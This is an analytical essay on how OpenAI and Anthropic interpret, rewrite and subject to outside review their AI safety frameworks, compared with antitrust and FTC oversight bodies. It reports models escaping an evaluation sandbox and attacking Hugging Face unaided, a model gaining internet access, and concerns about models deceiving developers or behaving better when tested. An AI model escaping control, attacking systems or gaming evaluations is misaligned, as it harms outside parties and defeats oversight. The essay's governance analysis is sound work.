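In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said that it included practices beyond what the law requires. There is a reasonable case for keeping the framework separate from a document written for SB 53, since that document can then use the law's definitions. SB 53 covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

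But the separation also makes a complaint like the Midas Project's harder to bring. If OpenAI leaves out a safeguard that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it can now argue that SB 53 does not require it to follow that document. The ban on misleading statements would still cover what OpenAI tells the public about managing catastrophic risk, including in the Preparedness Framework. Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, points out that Anthropic had already divided its commitments in a similar way.

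### After the models escaped

OpenAI's condition about autonomy became harder to rely on in July 2026, when its models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, reportedly acting without human direction for days. Johnston told Fortune that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*).

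One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released and treated as High. If Sol was autonomous in the framework's sense, OpenAI needed the safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" even under its own reading. But the models escaped during an evaluation, which OpenAI could argue is not a deployment, so neither reading would clearly have required these safeguards during the test.

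Some experts thought the models had reached Critical, the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. One route to Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the incident but accepted that this phrase left room for dispute. A second route requires only that a model, given a general goal, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models met the standard.

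In August, OpenAI applied the Critical level cautiously to another model, its upcoming Astra. After preliminary evidence that Astra might qualify, the company paused much of its work with the model until it could move that work into more secure systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes. The company also disclosed that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools.

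OpenAI's new monitoring rule covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

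This rule avoids the problem with GPT-5.3-Codex because nobody has to decide whether a model is autonomous before monitoring it. Staff still have to judge whether a new model is as capable as Sol, but they have a real model to compare it with. Six months after promising to clarify the disputed sentence, OpenAI also said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards for training and deployment together.

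A few days later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), it wanted the law to require companies to secure their development work better and to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the cost of complying could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but accepted that the protections might also be necessary. The law's existing revenue threshold would exempt many small companies unless California lowered it.

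The proposal would address a gap in SB 53, which requires companies to report safety incidents to the state mainly when they cause death, injury or catastrophic damage. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens during an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior. KQED applies this exception to OpenAI's test, which is debatable because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company.

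If the statute required monitoring, the duty would apply regardless of what a company wrote in its own framework. OpenAI could not avoid it by saying it had meant the duty to cover only autonomous models. Companies and the state could still disagree, however, about what counts as adequate monitoring.

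## A company rewriting its own safety framework: Anthropic

Anthropic has openly rewritten its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and published its reasons, whereas OpenAI called its change to the misalignment safeguard a clarification. The policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023. The early versions committed Anthropic to stop training a dangerous model if the company lacked the safeguards for it. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced that commitment with company plans, public goals and recommendations for the whole industry.

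### The original promise

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on September 19, 2023. In the May 2025 edition, the company described it as a promise not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

A model that crossed one of the policy's capability thresholds needed a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If the company could not meet the required level, it could not go ahead, so the policy implied a pause in training.

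Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what those models would be able to do. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped the policy would push its staff to finish safeguards on time, that other companies would copy the policy, and that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments to act. It already expected that it could not provide some later safeguards alone, such as protection against misuse by governments, and it counted on governments to help by the time those safeguards were needed.

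### Changes that kept the promise

Version 2.0 (October 2024) kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but loosened many of the rules for applying it. Under the first version, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would automatically have triggered stricter safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company later decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not need ASL-3 protection, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that called for more testing. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance, and began testing every six months instead of every three because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

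These are reasonable examples of early rules that turned out to be wrong. But Anthropic was also changing rules it had just failed to meet. In October 2024, it listed four ways it had fallen short of the first version of the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage might have required an update. It had not designed the tests in one area to show the safety margin the policy called for, and it had left some basic techniques out of other tests. The new version changed or clarified the rules involved in the first three.

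The shortfalls were small, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. But a company under a consent decree would have had to ask a judge for a longer testing interval, and the judge could have asked why it missed the old one.

In version 2.1 of its safety framework, published in March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It instead promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged the dropped promise in the changelog, but mentioned only the new one in the summary on its website.

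Version 2.2, on May 14, 2025, reduced the range of people that ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing a model. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people tricking a model into giving dangerous help, which doesn't require stealing it. That is plausible, but the company first put ASL-3 into effect that same month, so it also had an obvious interest in making the standard easier to meet.

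### Thresholds that were hard to apply

By early 2026 Anthropic could no longer tell with confidence whether its models had crossed some of the thresholds. It described pre-set capability levels as "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

Anthropic's main example was biology. Claude passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could not argue convincingly that the risk was low. But answering questions about biology does not prove that a model could help an amateur make a weapon, so the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

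The threshold for automating AI research caused similar trouble. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than the company would like. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from misalignment and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on those risks anyway, because it had promised one for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Like OpenAI's later monitoring rule, that promise required only a comparison with an existing model.

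Anthropic therefore handled its own uncertainty fairly well by applying safeguards when it was unsure. But it found that this uncertainty was a weak argument for persuading governments or other companies to do the same.

### What version 3.0 put in place of the promise

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. A table in it lists each dangerous capability, what Anthropic plans to do about it, and what the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are stricter than Anthropic's own plans, and Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

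Two new kinds of document accompany the table. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. These are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and the company will grade itself on them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous the company's models are and whether the benefits justify the risks.

Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, and to delay in certain situations that depend on what its competitors are doing. The first three rows below summarize the policy, and the last is inferred from it. "Highly capable" models are, roughly, those that could dramatically speed up AI research.

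| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it can |
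| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Several companies are close together, and at least one cannot show that its model is safe | No promise to delay |

The last situation is probably the most likely, and it is also the one in which a pause would hurt Anthropic most. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which makes clear evidence of a lead hard to get.

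Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy. The officer and the chief executive judge whether each risk assessment is good enough and propose changes to the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors. If Anthropic's main justification for going ahead is that other companies' models are already dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. This is a useful check, but it doesn't require approval from anyone outside Anthropic's own governance.

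The policy is also not the document Anthropic uses to comply with SB 53, so the law's rules on modifying a framework may not apply to it.

### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and no later version had appeared by early December.

| Version | Date | What it altered | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | April 2 | Redefined the threshold for automating AI research; stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it | Clearer, with some changes of substance |
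| 3.2 | April 29 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers; required regular briefings for it | Stricter |
| 3.3 | May 26 | Redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons; changed when Anthropic must publish an analysis of a single model | Mixed |
| 3.4 | July 8 | Narrowed the threshold for automating AI research; guaranteed the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff; required Anthropic to disclose that it had made redactions | Mostly looser |

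Version 3.3 raised the level of help a model must give to cross the biology threshold but lowered the harm the weapon must be able to cause. Previously, a model crossed the threshold by giving significant help to an expert-backed team making weapons capable of harm "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Now the model must replace one of the few hundred leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, but the weapon need only be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19.

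The threshold for AI research took more work. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, "into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either AI improving twice as fast or researchers becoming twice as productive. These are different because doubling the work that goes into research does not necessarily double the pace of progress.

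Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in April, uses the first meaning. In its example, AI normally improves ninefold in a year, counting both computing power and better methods, so doubling the rate means two ninefold improvements in a year, or 81-fold. The revision added that the threshold is also crossed if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

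The same revision changed the baseline Anthropic compares progress with from the actual pace between 2018 and 2024 to the pace it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research, a pace nobody can observe. Anthropic said on its website that the update did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

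In July, version 3.4 added the condition that progress must also be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but automated research kept it at its earlier level. This would meet the April condition, because progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but it would not meet the July one, because progress would be no faster than before.

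Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to detect AI improving itself at an ever faster rate, not steady progress. This seems right but incomplete. If AI did most of the research while the overall pace stayed the same, people could still lose track of how the company was building its models. Under the policy, this would cross the threshold only once AI could replace the entire research staff.

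### The threshold is met

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) used the July definition and listed it among the changes since the previous report. The company concluded that AI had sped up progress by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on access to the confidential version, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold".

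*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used the private figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. So even after Anthropic had defined the threshold three times, well-informed people with the same data could not be sure whether the models had crossed it. This supports the company's claim that such thresholds are hard to apply, but it also suggests that better wording will not solve the problem.

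On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", and said it was still assessing the data. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model, while the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

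The definition lets Anthropic rely on expectations, which is good because evidence of faster progress arrives late. The research behind a new model is over by the time anyone can test the model. But outsiders cannot check a forecast that the company has not published.

The 2025 version of the policy had a similar threshold for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, and Anthropic could not have continued past it without the required safeguards. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold leads to ambitious security research, detailed logging of AI development, systematic alignment tests and outside review. Anthropic has to delay only if one of the situations involving its competitors applies. Anthropic met the threshold less than nine months after it removed the general promise to stop.

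### Whether Anthropic should have changed the promise

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger to the world depends on what all the leading developers do. It said that if it stopped development while others continued, the companies with "the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

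Anthropic also argued that no company could implement some of the higher safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting models from the most capable government hackers, which found such security "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. American politics had shifted toward competition and economic growth, and the federal government had not adopted safety rules. Anthropic could have technically kept its old promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it wrote that this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

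That last point is a strong defense of how Anthropic made the change. A company that quietly interprets a difficult promise as an easy one misleads people who still rely on it. Anthropic rewrote the policy openly, so everyone could see what it no longer promised.

Critics, including many on the AI safety forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic's staff had presented the policy as binding. In October 2023, for example, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft it, published a post there called *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that such policies were a practical way to get AI companies to pause when it mattered. Anyone who read that and decided to support or join Anthropic had reason to think the company would stop if it had to.

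Anthropic can fairly say that it always called the policy a "living document" and published a procedure for changing it, so readers had reason to expect amendments. That defense is less convincing for this amendment, because readers could expect the company to update its tests and thresholds without expecting it to remove the main promise. Anthropic has also benefited from such promises. Amodei wrote in November that many recruits had joined because of the company's reputation for responsible practices, and that rivals became more interested in those practices as a result.

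The *Rufo* test for modifying a consent decree is a useful way to judge the rewrite, although no court would apply it here. The test requires a significant change in circumstances, ordinarily one that the party did not anticipate. Anthropic expected from the start that it could not meet the highest safeguards alone, but it did not expect governments to have done so little by the time it needed them. That is a real change, though a company that predicts "exponentially advancing" technology should probably have planned for governments to move slowly.

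*Rufo* also requires the revision to fit the change, and the rewrite looks weakest on this requirement. Anthropic's reasons support an exception for when a competitor is racing ahead without safeguards, but they do not explain why Anthropic should be free to continue in every close race unless it has strong evidence about its competitors. The 2024 and 2025 versions of the policy contained a narrower exception, which let Anthropic lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act.

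A narrower rule might have forced Anthropic to stop because of a safeguard nobody knew how to build. But Anthropic could have kept the promise to pause for the safeguards it could provide and made exceptions for the others one at a time, explaining each one. Outsiders would then have known when the company was using an exception and could have judged whether the facts justified it.

Anthropic says it wants a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its good practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this sometimes works, but considers Anthropic's own standards "still woefully inadequate". He also thinks its progress encourages others to build superintelligence faster. If he is right, weakening the promise to pause was especially harmful, because the promise was one of the few parts of the policy that could have slowed the race to superintelligence.

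### OpenAI's exception and rewrite

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework falls between Anthropic's old and new policies. It allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

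Under this clause, OpenAI's normal requirements apply until it announces an exception, whereas the stricter recommendations in Anthropic's version 3.0 do not bind Anthropic unless special conditions are met. With OpenAI's approach, outsiders can watch for a specific announcement and challenge the decision. But OpenAI still decides whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable, and a company under commercial pressure may be too quick to conclude that they are not.

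In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules and pause some reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported that month. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited internet access. Under the new arrangements, described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company prepares safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough. It also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

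OpenAI's rewrite mostly added duties, while Anthropic's removed one. Rewriting a framework can therefore strengthen it, and a rule that made amendments very difficult would have slowed OpenAI's response to a newly discovered danger. It would make sense to let companies add safeguards immediately but require more time and outside scrutiny before they remove any. Anthropic follows the same procedure for both kinds of change, and can publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

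### Anthropic slows down anyway

In September 2026, seven months after the rewrite, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow down, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". In a second essay on November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still described stopping or pausing AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable".

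Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei also announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to allow more time to protect it from theft and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up. The company would also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable.

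These steps are evidence that Anthropic will give up some of its lead without a rule forcing it to. They also weaken the argument that one company's restraint achieves little, since Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But a short delay sets a company back much less than an open-ended pause, which the old policy could have required.

The delay served much the same purpose as the original promise, since Anthropic held back training while it improved its safeguards. The old policy, however, would have set a condition for resuming training. Anthropic has not tied the new delay to a published standard of security or alignment, so outsiders cannot tell whether six weeks was enough, and the company could start training on any date without breaking its policy.

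Anthropic's public goals have had some effect. In February, it set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on October 6, almost three months early. This is good evidence that a nonbinding target can motivate staff, but weaker evidence about what happens when a target conflicts with a product launch, because better testing does not require the company to stop anything.

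On October 19, Anthropic added to its roadmap a plan for a framework on the pace of AI development, due by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged in the roadmap that policies meant to stop a company from deploying dangerous models may also need to address how fast research proceeds.

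## Outside bodies that decide what a commitment covers

OpenAI decided for itself whether its misalignment safeguard applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic decides whether its own models have crossed its thresholds. Other commitments give outsiders a role in such decisions. How much this helps depends on who chooses and pays the outsiders, what they can see, and whether the company must accept their answer.

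### Microsoft's technical committee

Microsoft's 2002 decree created a committee of three software experts to help the government check whether the company was complying. Microsoft and the government had an equal say in choosing the members, and Microsoft paid them. The committee reported to the government every six months and whenever it had reason to suspect a violation.

Two trade associations told the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit that this role was illusory because the committee's members had no legal expertise and nobody could use its findings in court. The court rejected both complaints in *Commonwealth of Massachusetts, ex rel. v. Microsoft Corporation* (2004). It accepted the government's argument that Microsoft's employees would speak more openly to a committee whose findings could not appear in court. The government could still use what the committee learned to build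 its own case.

The committee's most important work was testing the technical documents that Microsoft had to license to makers of server software. Its engineers found so many errors and gaps that Microsoft agreed in 2006 to rewrite the documents. The court extended much of the decree, which had been due to end in November 2007, until May 2011. Lawyers would probably have missed most of the errors. But the committee was checking how well Microsoft carried out a duty it clearly had, which is easier than deciding whether a duty covers a new product.

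### How much power Google's committee has

The 2025 judgment against Google created a five-member committee. The Justice Department, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each chose one member, and those three chose the other two. Google pays the members and their staff, and failing to pay promptly violates the judgment. Unless the court makes an exception, members cannot have worked for Google or a competitor in the six months before joining the committee, and cannot work for one in the year after leaving it.

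The judgment of the US District Court for the District of Columbia lets the members interview Google's employees, copy documents, use internal systems and study source code and algorithms. They must keep what they learn confidential and may not speak publicly about their work. They report to the plaintiffs every three months for the first three years, then every six months. The plaintiffs can use these reports as evidence against Google in court. Microsoft's decree did not allow such use.

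Google and the plaintiffs disagreed over how much this committee could decide. Google objected that the plaintiffs' draft gave the committee and the plaintiffs "substantive powers" to define what Google had to do. It wanted the committee to handle only technical questions, and called the broader role an "end-run" around Judge Mehta's refusal to impose a general ban on circumvention.

The most important of these powers was choosing which companies could receive Google's data and search results. An applicant has to meet security standards, pose no risk to national security and show a real plan to compete. Google wanted Judge Mehta to decide whether an applicant qualified, but he gave the decision to the plaintiffs, who must consult the committee. In his December opinion for the US District Court for the District of Columbia, he wrote that the judgment "is enforced by Plaintiffs" and that the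 committee exists to help them. He added that Microsoft's committee had much the same broad functions.

Google can still ask Judge Mehta to review any recommendation about what the judgment means or requires. The plaintiffs had complained in writing that Google could stall enforcement "simply by objecting", but their lawyer conceded at the October hearing that Google could object to almost anything. Mehta was uneasy about this right but granted it because both sides now agreed. He was "skeptical" of their assurance that they would bring him only the most important disputes.

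This arrangement seems fair to Google, because a committee that could extend the judgment beyond its wording on its own would be amending it without meeting the test for an amendment. But it also means the committee can't settle whether the judgment covers a new product if Google has enough at stake to object. The committee's main advantage is that it can give the judge a technically informed answer, based on evidence the plaintiffs would otherwise struggle to get.

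Mehta also accepted Google's proposal that companies receiving its data must requalify every year. The plaintiffs preferred to audit companies that looked suspicious, but he thought an audit would come too late to prevent misuse. The yearly check gives the committee a regular chance to notice changes in a company's products or plans.

### What Google's committee has done so far

Mehta appointed the first three members on January 21, 2026. The Justice Department selected the chair, former Microsoft executive Tammy Savage, according to Courthouse News. One of the two members who joined later had also worked at Microsoft, until 2015. Microsoft competes with Google in search, but both had left Microsoft long enough ago to satisfy the judgment. Google argued that the posts should be part time, with pay closer to what expert witnesses in the case had received, according to PYMNTS.

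The committee's first members could not start work until March 30, almost four months after the judgment, because the parties were negotiating their contracts, confidentiality terms and legal protection, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026). On April 2 the plaintiffs forwarded a request for Google's advice on keeping its information secure and for an interview with an expert. Google had provided neither by May 4. It responded faster to the committee's demand for documents about its existing licenses, delivering some within four days.

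In the same report, the plaintiffs estimated that Google's competitors would start receiving its data and search results in late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. Mehta had allowed a year for preparation, so this was not much slower than he expected. But a company hoping to build an AI search product with Google's data had to wait most of a year while its own competitors kept releasing new models.

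In May the two sides asked Mehta how much of the committee's evidence Google could see. Google wanted everything the committee had considered before making a recommendation. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) generally limits Google to the material the committee relied on, because competitors give the committee confidential information and might share less if Google could see it all. The Colorado-led states also wanted to keep applicants' business plans from Google's outside lawyers. Mehta refused to impose a blanket ban, but the lawyers can see a plan only if Google believes in good faith that it needs the plan to decide whether to object.

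At a June hearing, Judge Mehta said Google deserved more information about the technical committee itself, but predicted that future disputes could be resolved "very quickly" (Chris May, *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*, 2026). Google has told the court that the plaintiffs want measures beyond those the court envisioned in its remedies order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

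The parties spelled out part of the judgment's coverage after the committee's members and staff asked which companies counted as a "Competitor". Members and staff cannot work for a Competitor for a year after leaving, and the term includes any company that offers, or might soon offer, an AI product of the kind Mehta defined. In August, the U.S. Department of Justice and Google proposed a list of eleven companies in their *Joint Status Report* (2026), including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and Perplexity. The parties could add others by agreement or ask the judge to add them.

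Someone who wanted to join an unlisted company that might still count as a competitor would notify both sides. Either side could then object within five business days and would have to prove that the company met the definition. The list affects only these job restrictions and does not entitle anyone to Google's data. Still, this process is a practical way to apply a general definition to a changing industry, because most people can rely on the list and unclear cases get a quick answer.

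### Privacy assessors

Under an FTC privacy order, the company chooses and pays its outside assessor. The FTC must approve the choice, and under Facebook's 2020 order it can also remove the assessor. The assessor examines the company's privacy program every two years and reports its findings, but it can't require the company to do anything. If the company won't fix a problem the assessor finds, the FTC has to go to court or try to change the order.

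Critics have long doubted that assessors hired in this way are independent. The lawyer Megan Gray argued in a 2018 paper, *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, that the assessments were much weaker than real audits, partly because assessors accepted companies' own statements as evidence. For example, the accounting firm PwC found Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017, even though Facebook had learned during that period that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users.

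The 2020 order dealt with part of this criticism by requiring Facebook's assessor to gather and test evidence itself, and not rely primarily on what managers say. Facebook still pays the assessor, so the assessor has a reason to avoid findings that might lose it the job. But the new assessor's findings helped the FTC argue for a stricter order in 2023, so an assessor that the company pays can be critical, at least when the order requires real testing.

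The government can also put pressure on an assessor, as the Ernst & Young partner's testimony about Twitter suggests. An agency that can reject or remove an assessor has some power over it, so letting the FTC choose the assessor would not guarantee independence.

Assessors judge whether a company's program works. They rarely have to decide whether an order covers a product, because the main duties in orders like Meta's apply to every product. The FTC's stalled 2023 proposal would have let Meta's assessor hold up new products. Meta would have been paying the firm whose approval it needed to launch them, which would have made the old worry about companies paying their own assessors much more serious.

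### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a business to raise money. When it restructured that business in October 2025, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both officials supervise charities and could have sued to stop the plan. Delaware stated that it did not object, and California signed a memorandum of understanding. Both relied on similar commitments from OpenAI.

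The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. When those directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the interests of shareholders. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so the directors have much discretion. OpenAI also agreed to tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

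The commitment that matters most for later models concerns the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks, or can halt its release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee therefore does not have to decide what an ambiguous threshold means before intervening. For example, it could have required the disputed safeguard for GPT-5.3-Codex even if OpenAI had interpreted its framework correctly.

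The committee's power is less clear for models that OpenAI uses only internally. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, so it can probably demand safeguards during training. But the strongest measure the agreements mention is halting a release, which would not have helped in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from inside a test.

The committee is also only partly an outside body, because its members are directors of the foundation that controls OpenAI. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has some distance from commercial decisions because he does not sit on the company's board, though he can attend its meetings and see the information its members receive. The committee's proceedings are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how readily it uses its power. For that reason, Kolter declined in November 2025 to tell the Associated Press whether the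 committee had ever stopped or changed a release.

The attorneys general do not approve individual models. They can question OpenAI, and could presumably sue if it took away the committee's authority or ignored its instructions. They would find it much harder to challenge the committee's decision that a model was safe enough, since the agreements leave that judgment to the committee.

### A panel to verify artificial general intelligence

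Under the original terms of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, one of its main investors, Microsoft's license did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI, so OpenAI had a financial reason to declare this early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the claim.

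In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. If the panel confirmed it, OpenAI would no longer owe Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which were otherwise due to last until 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 either way.

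The companies did not announce who would choose or pay the experts, what the experts could examine, or what definition they would use. The evidence and expertise needed would have depended heavily on the definition. The charter's wording would have required evidence about what AI could do across most of the economy. The Information had reported in 2024 that the companies privately used a financial test, based on whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, which accountants might have been better able to apply than AI researchers.

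In April 2026 the companies changed the agreement again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. Microsoft's license still lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The change left the panel with little or nothing to decide, apparently before it had considered any claims.

Two companies with billions of dollars at stake replaced a test of future capability with dates and a payment cap. That made sense for a commercial contract, because both sides mainly needed to know how much they would pay and for how long. It would work less well for a safety commitment, because no one can predict when a model will become dangerous.

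### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's policy requires outside review once its models meet the threshold for automating AI research. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review before then, and reviewers need its approval. The reviewers see the full risk report or a lightly redacted version, and publish their conclusions. Anthropic does not have to follow their advice.

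The first reviews took place before the policy required any. In October 2025 the testing organization METR reviewed a trial report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users or developers. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of such sabotage causing a catastrophe was very low, but disagreed with some of Anthropic's reasoning. It reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 but wanted stronger evidence, partly because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual.

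METR came closer to deciding whether a commitment applied when it reviewed the August risk report and found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the research threshold. Nobody else discussed in this section has publicly applied a safety framework's threshold to actual models.

The review did not bind Anthropic, but before the company disclosed in November that it had met the threshold, METR had told the public that the question was close. If Anthropic had kept insisting that it was far from the threshold, readers would have had good reason to doubt it. METR has less reason to please the company than a privacy assessor does, because its policy is not to take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. But it does depend on them for access, and a company that disliked a review could give it less access the next time.

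Anthropic has now met the threshold, so outside review should be mandatory for its next risk report. That review will be a better test of the arrangement, because Anthropic could have declined the earlier ones without breaking its policy.

### Which of them can keep up with new models

Leading AI developers now release models within weeks of each other, and most of these bodies work much more slowly.

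| Body | When it normally acts | Whether it can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Google's technical committee | Reports every three months at first; investigates complaints as they arrive | No; the plaintiffs would have to ask the judge |
| FTC privacy assessor | Every two years | No |
| OpenAI's safety committee, under the attorneys general's agreements | Whenever it chooses | Yes |
| Panel on artificial general intelligence | After a declaration by OpenAI, with no published deadline | No; it could affect only the contract with Microsoft |
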